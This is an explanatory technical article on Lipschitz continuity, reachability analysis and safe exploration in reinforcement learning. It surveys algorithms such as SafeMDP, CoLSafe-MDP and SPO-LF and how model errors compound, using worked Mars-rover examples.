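# Lipschitz Bounds and Reachability for Safe Learning, With and Without a Dynamics Model

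## What does a Lipschitz constant tell us about safety at an untried state?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error when some errors would do lasting damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In robots, vehicles and industrial plant, for example, one bad trial can break the hardware. Much of the theory uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change. If the constant is known, a measurement at one point limits what the quantity's value can be nearby.

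Our example is a rover on a slope. Its *state* is everything about it that affects what happens next, which here means its position and, if it moves fast enough for speed to matter, its speed. An *action* is a command, such as driving one metre north. The *dynamics*, f, give the next state from the current state and action, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A model-based learner fits an approximation of f to the transitions it has observed, then plans with it. A model-free learner uses experience to directly learn a policy or a value function, which scores states by what follows from them.

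In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) simulated the Mars Science Laboratory rover on real elevation maps of Mars. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the slope limit at 25° to be cautious. Their safety function depended on the direction of travel, because a rover may be able to drive down a bank it cannot climb. The numbers below simplify this by using only the slope at each position. The safety function g(s) is 25 minus the slope in degrees, and the safety threshold is zero, so a rover on a 24° slope has a safety margin of 1.

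### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the basic obstacle as the "Heaven or Hell problem". A learner has two actions available, one with unbounded positive reward and the other with unbounded negative reward, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No algorithm can guarantee low regret (the gap between the reward the learner collects and the reward of the best choices), because the learner can only tell the actions apart by taking one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a version that unfolds over time, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot safely try an unexplored action, which might be disastrous, but it also cannot ignore the action, since it might be the good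 one.

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Either someone resets the system at intervals, or some policy leads from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. A guarantee can also overlook irrecoverable errors because of how it defines regret. Plaut and colleagues point out that if regret is measured only on the states the learner visits, a learner trapped where all its remaining actions are equally bad counts as a success, because any action it chooses is optimal.

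If errors can be permanent, the learner needs information from somewhere else. A designer can supply the safety constraint itself, a fallback action that is always harmless, or a mentor who answers questions. The designer can also make the Lipschitz assumption, which is that similar situations have similar outcomes, with a number to quantify "similar". In practice, this assumption is usually combined with one of the others. Liaw and Plaut combine it with an option to abstain, and Plaut and colleagues combine a closely related assumption with a mentor. Turchetta and colleagues note that without any such regularity, for instance where the safety function is discontinuous, exploration with no unsafe visits is impossible. For example, a rover could measure gentle ground all the way to the edge of a cliff and still have learned nothing about the next metre.

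### The m/L certificate

A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a finite number L such that, for every pair of states s and s′,

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′),

where d is a distance between states. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the Lipschitz constant as the supremum, over all pairs, of the change in output divided by the change in input. Any larger number satisfies the inequality too, so a safety argument needs only an upper bound. The number has no meaning apart from the distance: if the state includes speed as well as position, someone has to decide how many metres a difference of one metre per second is worth.

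Now let h be the threshold and suppose that the rover measures g(s) = h + m. The inequality limits how much lower g can be at another state:

g(s′) ≥ g(s) − L · d(s, s′) = h + m − L · d(s, s′).

The right-hand side is at least h when d(s, s′) ≤ m/L. Every state within m/L of s therefore satisfies the constraint, even if the system has never visited it.

If the slope changes by at most 2° per metre, the rover on its 24° slope, with m = 1, has a certified radius of 1/2 = 0.5 m. On a 15° slope the margin is 10 and the radius is 5 m, so a measurement far from the limit certifies a much larger area than one near it. If L doubles to 4° per metre, the first radius halves to 0.25 m and the certified area falls to a quarter. In a state space with n variables, the certified volume falls by a factor of 2ⁿ, or 4,096 for twelve variables. A needlessly large L therefore shrinks the certified region, but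 one that is too small is worse, because the certificate may then be false. The designer also has to fix L before exploration starts, because estimating it requires queries that must already be safe, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes the bound as a cone with its tip at each observation, widening at slope L. Noise lowers the tip. If the sensor error is at most E, the rover can rely on a margin of only m − E, and the radius becomes (m − E)/L. With an error of 0.2°, the half-metre radius above shrinks to 0.4 m. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) present a controller-tuning algorithm in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* whose safety relies on a known Lipschitz bound and a known bound on the noise. Like similar algorithms, it also needs a seed set of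 points known to be safe, from which the first cones extend.

A state outside the radius may be safe, but the certificate cannot establish that. Better reasoning from the same measurement cannot enlarge the radius, as a pair of functions in Liaw and Plaut's work shows. Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar an input x is by its distance ‖x‖ from a familiar origin, and consider two possible rewards for acting on it: a constant 1, and 1 − L‖x‖. Both are Lipschitz with constant L and equal 1 at the origin. Neither is negative up to a distance of 1/L, but beyond that acting is good under the first and harmful under the second, and no observation at the origin can distinguish them. Liaw and Plaut use this pair to prove that when every input lies as far out as the number of rounds T, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. A Lipschitz bound also limits only how fast outcomes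 get worse, not how bad they can become. They prove that if the expected distance of the inputs is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can incur infinite expected regret.

### Which function is smooth?

The certificate used a Lipschitz constant of the safety function to show that the slope at s′ is acceptable, so the constraint is met at that one moment. We need the dynamics to conclude anything about the next moment.

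Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L_f in the state. Two copies of the rover that start a distance δ apart and receive the same commands are at most L_f · δ apart after one step and L_f^t · δ apart after t steps, because the constants of composed functions multiply. The safety function at step t then differs between them by at most L · L_f^t · δ. With L_f = 1.1 and a starting difference of 10 cm, the rovers are within 26 cm of each other after ten steps, and the slopes beneath them differ by at most about half a degree. After fifty steps the bounds are nearly 12 m and 23°, which are too loose to be useful. Smooth dynamics therefore support predictions over only a limited number of steps, and learned dynamics add error at each one.

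A long-run value function assigns each state a number that describes the whole future from that state, such as the worst safety margin that will occur under the best policy, or how well that policy can reach a target without breaking a constraint on the way. If such a function had a known Lipschitz constant, the m/L argument would certify entire futures from neighbouring states. However, the function need not inherit smoothness from g and f.

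Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, give an example with a single state variable:

x_{t+1} = 1.01·x_t + 0.01·(u_t + d_t).

The controller chooses u between −1 and 1, a disturbance d varies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the task is to bring x below −1 while keeping it above −2. The controller succeeds from every starting state between −2 and 0.5. It fails from 0.5 upward, because at 0.5 the outward drift exactly cancels its advantage over the worst disturbance. The functions that measure progress towards the target and the constraint both change at a rate of at most 1, and L_f is only 1.01. Yet the value function jumps at x = 0.5, where we calculate from the definitions that it drops from roughly 0.5 just below that point to −1.5 at it. Anyone who assumed that the value function had constant 1 would find a margin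 of about 0.5 at x = 0.4 and certify every state up to 0.9, even though the controller fails from all the states between 0.5 and 0.9.

The jump comes from the factor L_f^t, which grows without limit over an infinite horizon when L_f exceeds 1. Li and colleagues remove it with a discount factor γ, multiplying margins t steps ahead by γ^t. The discounted margins from two neighbouring starts then differ by at most L · (γL_f)^t · δ. They prove that whenever γL_f < 1, the value function is Lipschitz with the larger of the two original constants. In their example this requires γ below about 0.990. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) gives the continuous-time version, in which L_f must be smaller than the discount rate.

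Discounting doesn't change the sign of the exact value function, so the set of successful starts stays the same, but the margins shrink. At γ = 0.99, the trajectory from x = 0.4 takes about 300 steps to get well inside the target, and the value at that start drops to about 0.024. The certificate is now correct but much more conservative, since it covers only 0.024 on either side of the start, while the true boundary is 0.1 away.

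### Safe now, able to return, safe for ever

A state is safe now if it satisfies the constraint. It is returnable if the system can return from it to a known safe set without leaving safe states. It is safe forever if some policy can keep the system within the constraint indefinitely.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on a 120 by 70 metre map containing a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A version that enforced the slope limit but didn't check whether the rover could return soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for a way back but had no slope limit, so it treated every place as reachable, crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe action. The full method, which enforced both requirements, explored the ground around the crater without entering it.

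An immediate safety bound cannot establish returnability, however tight it is. Suppose two rovers on identical terrain differ only in their dynamics, and only one has enough grip to climb back out of the crater. The slope function, L and the measurements are the same for both rovers, so every m/L radius is also the same.

A certificate that a state is safe now also doesn't guarantee safety over time. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes robots that are still some distance from an obstacle but can no longer avoid hitting it because of their speed, their orientation, or the obstacle's motion. A robot that travels at 3 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 3 m to stop. If it is heading straight for a wall 2 m away, its margin in distance is 2 m. The certificate correctly declares every position within 2 m of the robot free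 of collision at this instant, but the crash is already certain. Derajić notes that for avoidance problems like this one, the long-run value never exceeds the immediate margin. One can therefore write the long-run value as the immediate margin minus a nonnegative correction for the dynamics.

Being able to return is also different from being safe for ever. A rover that cannot climb out of the crater can still sit at the bottom indefinitely without breaking any slope limit, so it is safe for ever but cannot explore further. The ability to return does imply safety for ever if the system can then remain in the safe set. Researchers commonly assume this of the seed set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, assumes a starting set in which the system always has an action that is certain not to violate the constraint.

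When outcomes are random, it may not make sense to ask whether a state is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take it. If a rover has a 1% chance of slipping each time it crosses a ledge, a single crossing may be acceptable, but a policy that crosses a hundred times has about a 63% chance of slipping at least once. They therefore call a policy safe if the rover is sufficiently likely to get home whenever the operator calls it back.

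Reachability analysis is the standard way to answer questions about a system's future when its dynamics are available. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between forward and backward reachable sets. The forward reachable set contains every state the system could be in after a given time, starting from a given initial set. If the forward sets for all times up to a horizon contain no unsafe states, the system is safe up to that horizon. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can reach a given target set.

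The meaning of a backward set depends on the target. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) explains that if the target is unsafe, the set contains the states that cannot avoid it whatever the controller does. If the horizon is unlimited, all states outside this set are safe forever. If the target is a goal, the set contains the states that a controller can steer into it despite the worst disturbance. Returnability is a problem of this second kind, with the seed set as the goal and the safety constraint in force along the way. Bansal and colleagues warn that the computation needed to find these sets on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

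Lipschitz constants give a faster forward calculation. It starts with a ball of radius δ around the rover's estimated state, multiplies the radius by L_f at each step of the plan, and compares the result with the certified radius m/L at each predicted position. If the ball fits inside the certified radius every time, the whole plan satisfies the constraint. A ten-step check covers only those ten steps, though, unless the last ball also lies inside a set already known to be safe forever.

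## How does a set of known safe states grow during exploration?

A seed set can be as small as the square the rover is parked on. To expand it, the rover must enter states whose safety it has inferred from measurements elsewhere. Each new measurement may then let it certify more states as safe. The safety function, the dynamics or both may be unknown.

### Requiring a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel represent uncertainty about the dynamics with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics. Under their definition, an exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy takes the rover home with probability at least δ after a recall at a random time. This probability averages over both the belief and chance events along the way.

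A single return policy has to work across the whole belief about the dynamics. Suppose a rover can leave a plateau only by a northern ramp or only by a western one, with equal probability, and trying the wrong ramp wrecks it. A way home always exists, but the rover finds it only half the time. Averaging the possible dynamics into one model can also mislead. If a ramp is either always passable or never passable, with equal probability, each attempt in the averaged model has an independent 50% chance of success, which gives a 99.9% chance of success within ten attempts. The true chance is 50%, because a ramp that fails once will fail every time.

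Ideally the rover would choose the best exploration policy from all the δ-safe ones. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof encodes 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, as a journey home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false conditions, and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one condition true in every clause. Each clause becomes a stage of the journey with three parallel crossings, and a crossing is open exactly when its condition is true. The rover has some chance of getting home only if some assignment opens a crossing at every stage, so an algorithm that could decide whether the journey is safe could also solve the puzzle.

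The difficulty is that one variable can control crossings in several stages, so their uncertainties are correlated. Safe exploration usually needs these correlations because without them the rover could learn about a place only by going there.

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm searches a smaller set of policies whose safety is easier to verify. It plans with the averaged dynamics but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step. For a move that either always works, with probability p, or never works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 at p = 0.8 and zero when the outcome is certain. They prove that the resulting score never exceeds the true probability of getting home, so any policy that scores at least δ is δ-safe. The test also rejects some safe policies. In their grid worlds, the penalty was about twice as large as it needed to be.

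They simulated 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares, and measured how much each method reduced the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the terrain model. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced entropy by 3,214. Safe exploration reduced it by 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and by 35,975 at δ = 0.70. The safety constraint improved exploration here because a stuck rover gathers no new information. A constraint of 0.98 computed from the averaged dynamics, without the penalty, did as badly as no constraint. Planning each step took 5.9 seconds at δ = 0.98 and 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration.

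### SafeMDP: known dynamics, unknown safety function

Turchetta and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the transition function is known and deterministic, and that only the safety function g is unknown. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, can then find a way back by searching a graph of states already certified as safe. The designer supplies the threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L, and a seed set whose states can all reach one another without leaving the set.

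The algorithm begins each round by estimating g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given the measurements so far, the Gaussian process provides a mean μ and standard deviation σ for g at every state, with σ smallest near the places the rover has measured. The algorithm forms the interval μ ± √β·σ, where β sets the level of caution, and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same state. The resulting interval has a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s). Because this interval can only shrink from round to round, l(s) never decreases, so a state that the algorithm has certified stays certified.

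The algorithm then applies the m/L certificate, with the lower bound in place of an exact measurement. If Ŝ is the safe set from the previous round, the new candidates are

S = { s : l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝ }.

A candidate must also pass two tests based on the map. The reach operator keeps only the states that the rover can enter from Ŝ in one action. The return operator starts with Ŝ and repeatedly adds candidates from which one action leads to a state already in the set, until it finds no more. It therefore never adds the floor of a crater that the rover cannot leave. The states that pass all the tests form the new safe set.

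The rover next chooses where to measure from among the *expanders*, which are states in the safe set where a high enough reading would certify a new state. Formally, s is an expander if u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one state s′ outside S. Suppose that L is 2° per metre and the nearest uncertified state is 3 m away, so the margin there could be up to 6° lower than at s. If the rover's margin at s lies between 1° and 7°, then s is an expander, because a reading of 7° would leave at least 1° to spare at the new state. If the margin lies between 1° and 4°, s is not an expander. The rover drives to the expander with the widest interval by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts the next round. It stops when no expanders remain or when their widest interval is at most a chosen accuracy ε. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends the approach to random outcomes. It also uses lower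 bounds to grow a pessimistic safe set and upper bounds to grow an optimistic one, and further exploration is useful where the two sets differ.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now the permitted probability of failure), every state the rover visits satisfies the constraint. They also prove that exploration is complete. Let R_ε be the set an explorer would obtain by repeating the three tests forever if it could learn g to within ε at each certified state, so that R_0 is the set obtainable with perfect measurements. Completeness means that, after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm's safe set contains all of R_ε and nothing outside R_0. Halving ε at least quadruples their bound on the number of measurements.

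Exploration that is complete in this sense can still miss safe states. If an impassable ridge separates the seed set from a safe plain, the plain is outside R_0. A needlessly large L can also stop the expansion on open ground. On a uniform 24° slope the rover has a margin of 1° everywhere, but with L = 2° per metre and squares 1 m apart, it needs a margin of more than 2° to certify the next square. It would remain in its seed set even though the whole slope is safe.

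The rover experiment used the crater map described earlier, with 1-metre squares and four possible moves. Turchetta and colleagues modelled the terrain heights with a Gaussian process and set the measurement noise to 7.5 cm. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe action. A version that measured the most uncertain safe transition, whether or not it was an expander, was also safe but covered only a small part of that area. Random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe action.

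These results support the exploration strategy more than they support the theorem. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues certified transitions directly from the Gaussian-process intervals and used L only to find expanders. They also fixed β at 2, so the intervals extended about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. The theorem requires

β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ),

where B limits how rough g can be and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide. With B = 0, γ_t = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 525, the intervals would extend nearly 490 standard deviations on each side. After a single height measurement with 7.5 cm of noise, the rover would know the height only to within about 37 m. Turchetta and colleagues explain that β = 2 aims for safety at each iteration, rather than over the whole run.

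### When the dynamics are unknown

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a further problem for an explorer that does not know in advance where actions lead. To enlarge its safe region, the explorer has to learn what actions do outside the region, but it can collect data only inside. These data are informative about the outside only if the dynamics f are continuous in some way, and the usual assumption is that f is Lipschitz in the state and the action.

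In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) build an algorithm directly on this assumption, without a Gaussian process or a separate safety function. They count a state as safe if the robot can certainly return from it to the seed set. The dynamics must be deterministic, and the designer supplies two Lipschitz constants, L_s for changes in the state and L_a for changes in the action. The robot starts with known routes between all the states in the seed set.

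Suppose the robot once took action a′ in state s′ and arrived at s″. The outcome of action a in state s must then lie in a ball around s″ with radius

L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′).

Every recorded transition gives such a ball. The true outcome lies in all of them, so it lies in their intersection.

For example, let the state be a single number, fix the action and set L_s = 1. The robot has observed f(0) = 0.5 and f(0.4) = 0.8. The state 0.2 is 0.2 away from both observed states, so the first observation confines f(0.2) to [0.3, 0.7] and the second confines it to [0.6, 1.0]. f(0.2) must therefore lie in their intersection, [0.6, 0.7]. If the safe set is [0, 0.75], the action is safe at 0.2 even though the robot doesn't know exactly where it will land. If the safe set ends at 0.65, the robot cannot certify the action, even if the true outcome is 0.62. The result also depends heavily on L_s.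 With L_s = 2, the same observations give [0.4, 0.9], which is five times as wide and no longer fits inside [0, 0.75].

A state joins the safe set when at least one action there can lead only to states already in the set. The algorithm repeats this test until it finds no more states, because each addition can allow others to qualify. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the enlarged set is safe by showing that the robot can take the certified action, land somewhere in the old set, and follow the recovery plan that already exists from there. Since the robot observes where it has landed before choosing its next action, the uncertainty does not multiply from step to step as it would under a plan fixed in advance.

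To choose what to try next, the algorithm estimates how much each action would narrow the possible outcomes of all state-action pairs, then divides this by the number of moves needed to reach the relevant state and try the action. In simulated navigation tasks on a line, Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with random exploration, random choices among safe actions, and the more obvious rule of favouring actions expected to add the most states to the safe set.

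In the first task, a robot jumps on ground that becomes muddy more than 3 units from the centre and immobilises it at 9 units. Random exploration got stuck after a few actions, while the methods restricted to safe actions did not. The rule based on immediate growth did well at first but later fell behind even random choice among safe actions. Bıyık and colleagues' rule expanded the safe set most efficiently.

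In the second task the robot makes short jumps on hilly ground that eventually becomes too steep for it to return. The largest safe set on the grid ran from −6.6 to 6.6. The growth-seeking rule reached −6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other, because it kept the robot near the boundary it had already reached. Bıyık and colleagues' rule again did best, though no method found the whole safe set within 600 actions. Random exploration didn't crash in this task, so only the mud task showed a benefit from the safety constraint. Small jumps were unlikely to take the robot out of the safe set, and the hills pushed it back towards the centre.

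Both tasks have a single state variable, and the method would be hard to extend to tasks with many. The number of states on the boundary of the safe set grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the algorithm has to explore that boundary because it doesn't extrapolate beyond what the Lipschitz bounds allow. Bıyık and colleagues note that the robot could instead learn L_s and L_a as it goes, or the method could allow for random disturbances, but either change would remove the algorithm's deterministic guarantee.

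### Reducing the computation

Gaussian processes are also slow to update, because the time needed grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) address this problem in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. They use SafeMDP's setting, with known deterministic transitions and an unknown safety function, and add an unknown reward. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, first explores until its uncertainty about the certified states is small enough, then maximises reward within the safe set.

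It estimates g at each state by the Nadaraya-Watson method, a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023) had already used this estimator in place of Gaussian processes to explore controller settings in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*. On a finite grid, the method needs very little computation because the program stores a few running sums for each cell, and a new measurement changes only the sums of cells within λ. The time per update therefore does not grow with the number of measurements.

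The estimate is off by at most

L · λ + (a term for noise)

with high probability. The first part is there because a measurement taken λ away may differ from the local value by L · λ. The noise term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of nearby measurements, but L · λ never shrinks. With L = 2° per metre and λ = 1 m, the lower bound on a uniform slope stays 2° below the true margin however long the rover measures. It needs another 2° to certify the next 1-metre square. SafeMDP, whose intervals can become as narrow as desired, could therefore expand across uniform slopes of almost 23°, while CoLSafe-MDP would stop at about 21°. A smaller λ reduces this loss, but then fewer measurements contribute to each estimate.

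Murali and colleagues assume a safe seed set, noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and a safety function and reward that are both Lipschitz with a known constant. They don't need the separate bound on roughness that SafeMDP's theorem uses. Under these assumptions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the rover never enters an unsafe state, and that the exploration phase ends after finitely many steps with a policy close to the best one in the safe set.

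They tested the algorithm on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29°, against SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time to exploit the reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The reduction in computing time fits the analysis, but the count of certified states is doubtful. A 40 by 40 grid has 1,600 cells, and Murali and colleagues describe a sixth of them as unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops expanding the safe set early if the best policy leads back inside it, which would reduce its count. The difference of one violation is too small to show that either method is safer. Murali and colleagues also took L = 0.08 from an artificial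 grid and used it for the Martian terrain, where the theorem applies only if the terrain varies that slowly.

CoLSafe-MDP expands the safe set more cautiously than a Gaussian process method and needs more iterations, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. Because it also needs less computation, it suits a rover with a weak processor and quick measurements. If every measurement requires a long drive, a Gaussian process may be worth the extra computation.

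### Safety functions with cliffs

These methods all rely on some quantity varying gradually from one state to the next. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) argue that safety does not vary gradually in many environments. In driving, for example, it changes sharply depending on whether another vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

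On a finite grid some Lipschitz constant always exists, but a single cliff can make it too large to be useful. Suppose the slope jumps from 10° to 70° between two adjacent 1-metre squares. L must then be at least 60° per metre, and it applies everywhere on the map. Even on flat ground, where the margin is 25°, the certified radius is only 25/60 = 0.42 m, so the rover can't certify any neighbouring square, however far away the cliff is.

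Wachi and colleagues use sensors that can see ahead. Their algorithm, SPO-LF, receives a list of numbers φ(s), called a feature vector, for every state within sensor range. It might contain distances to nearby obstacles, for example. They assume that

g(s) = μ(φ(s) · θ),

where θ is an unknown list of weights and μ is a known increasing function. The robot measures g only where it stands. It uses these measurements to estimate θ, then applies the estimate to the features of the states ahead. Two adjacent squares can receive opposite predictions if they look different to the sensors.

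The uncertainty in a prediction depends on how often the robot has measured similar features. Suppose there are two features and the robot has measured a hundred squares with features (1, 0) but only one with (0, 1). The error bound is then ten times as wide for a new (0, 1) square as for a new (1, 0) square. The algorithm certifies a state only if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold and the state passes reach and return tests like SafeMDP's. A state outside the seed set must also have been seen by the robot's sensors.

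This approach still requires a form of smoothness. Wachi and colleagues assume that the slope of μ is bounded, so g differs between two feature vectors by at most a constant times the distance between them. The Lipschitz condition therefore applies to sensor readings instead of locations, and a cliff does not violate it as long as the readings change sharply at the cliff's edge.

The first test of SPO-LF used a 25 by 25 grid with five random features per square and a 7 by 7 field of view. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, while a version that ignored safety averaged 3.4 and random exploration averaged 49. A Gaussian-process method based on location was also safe but did not find a near-optimal policy. The test favoured SPO-LF because the safety values came from the kind of model it assumes.

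The second test used Safety-Gym, a simulator in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The features came from simulated laser range readings. In 200 runs, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions. Three standard deep-learning methods with safety constraints earned comparable rewards but made mistakes while learning.

The guarantee requires enough varied data to fit the model before exploration starts. Wachi and colleagues supplied 10 samples in the first test and 40 in the second. They also assume known transitions, though they suggest that Bıyık and colleagues' construction could remove this requirement. They don't prove that the algorithm eventually finds the whole safe region, because it checks whether states are safe only as far as its search for reward requires. The sensors must also register whatever makes a state dangerous. If a thin crust over soft sand produces the same readings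 as firm ground, the model gives both the same safety value, and the rover may drive onto sand falsely certified as safe.

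## How far ahead can a learned dynamics model be trusted?

Bıyık and colleagues' robot needed bounds for only one step at a time. A planner that looks further ahead has to feed each prediction back into the model to get the next one. With learned dynamics, each prediction is slightly wrong, so the next one starts from a slightly wrong state. Deciding how much of a plan to trust requires a bound on the error of one prediction and a rule for how these errors accumulate.

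### The error of one prediction

Let f̂ be the learned dynamics and err(s, a) = f(s, a) − f̂(s, a) its error. The training data contain the true outcome for each recorded state-action pair, so the error there is known exactly. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, bound the error everywhere else by assuming that it is Lipschitz. For a recorded pair (s̄, ā) and a new pair (s, a), the triangle inequality gives

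‖err(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖err(s̄, ā)‖ + ‖err(s, a) − err(s̄, ā)‖ ≤ ‖err(s̄, ā)‖ + L_err · d,

where d is the distance between the two pairs and L_err is the Lipschitz constant of the error. Suppose the rover's model was wrong by 2 cm on a recorded move and L_err is 0.05. On a new move at a distance of 0.4 m from the recorded one, the model is wrong by at most 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04 m.

L_err can be much smaller than L_f, the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics f. Where f changes quickly and the model f̂ has learned to change with it, the difference between them hardly varies. Bıyık and colleagues' balls are the special case in which the prediction is the recorded outcome, so their radius grows at the full rate L_f. L_err can also be large when a flexible model matches the data exactly but swings widely between data points, so low training error alone does not bound the error at new points.

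For a single bound over a whole region, let b be the greatest distance from any pair in the region to the nearest training pair, and let e_max be the largest training error there. The error in the region is then at most

ε = L_err · b + e_max.

In a one-dimensional example, Knuth and colleagues had L_err = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e_max = 0.116, which gives ε = L_err · b + e_max = 0.186. More data would have reduced only the first term, so the bound could not have fallen below 0.116 without a better fit.

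The bound applies in the *trusted domain*, which is the union of balls of radius r around the training pairs, leaving out pairs that the model fits unusually badly. A plan must stay at least ε from the edge of this domain, because the true next state may be that far from the predicted one. This is hard to check in general, since it may take several balls together to cover the area around a planned pair. It becomes easy if L_err < 1 and r > e_max/(1 − L_err). No pair in the domain is further than r from the data, so ε is at most L_err · r + e_max, which is less than r. Any planned pair within r − ε of a single training pair is then far enough from the edge. With L_err = 0.2 and e_max = 0.1, r must exceed 0.125. At r = 0.2, ε is at most 0.14, so planned pairs may be up to 0.06 from a training pair.

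This argument requires deterministic dynamics. If the same action in the same state can have two outcomes, the error changes by a nonzero amount over zero distance, and no finite L_err exists. Knuth and colleagues also have to estimate L_err from samples, and the argument fails if their estimate is too low.

### How errors accumulate

Let s_t be the true state after t steps, ŝ_t the predicted state under the same commands, and e_t the distance between them. One step later,

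e_{t+1} = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − f̂(ŝ_t, a_t)‖
≤ ‖f(s_t, a_t) − f(ŝ_t, a_t)‖ + ‖f(ŝ_t, a_t) − f̂(ŝ_t, a_t)‖
≤ L · e_t + ε.

The dynamics stretch the existing gap by at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. Repeating this from the start gives

e_t ≤ L^t · e_0 + ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^{t−1}).

The balls of these radii around the predicted states form a tube that contains the true trajectory, so the plan is safe if the tube contains no unsafe states. With a one-step error of 0.01 and no initial error, the radius depends strongly on L:

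| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | never exceeds 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | grows exponentially |

If the rover can tolerate a deviation of 1, the model with L = 1.1 can be trusted for 25 steps. Halving its one-step error extends this only to 31 steps, and making it a hundred times as accurate extends it to 72. When L is above 1, better training therefore does little to extend how far ahead the model can be trusted.

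*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, as above. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) splits the gap the other way and uses the learned model's constant instead. An engineer can bound that constant from the model's weights, but the one-step error bound must then hold at the true states, which aren't known in advance. With the true dynamics' constant, the error bound has to hold only at the predicted states, which the planner can check, but the constant is uncertain. If the whole tube stays inside the trusted domain, the error condition holds in both versions.

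*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes an L above 1 as the norm in chaotic systems and in manipulation tasks that involve contact, and proposes training a model to predict the state K steps ahead directly. The direct prediction still has error, but the recursion does not amplify it. With the numbers above, direct prediction has the better bound at 50 steps if its error is below 11.6, and at 10 steps if its error is below 0.16. But the bound covers only the endpoint, so a safety check would also need a prediction for every step before it.

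*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead uses layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, to limit the predicted state to moving at most a fixed distance per step. This stops predictions from growing exponentially, but it doesn't make them accurate, because the error bound is just the size of the predicted state plus the size of the true one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding errors, including ensembles of models and shorter prediction horizons, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

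### Random outcomes

If outcomes are random, the truth and the prediction are both probability distributions, so the recursion requires a distance between them. Asadi and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, this is the shortest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other.

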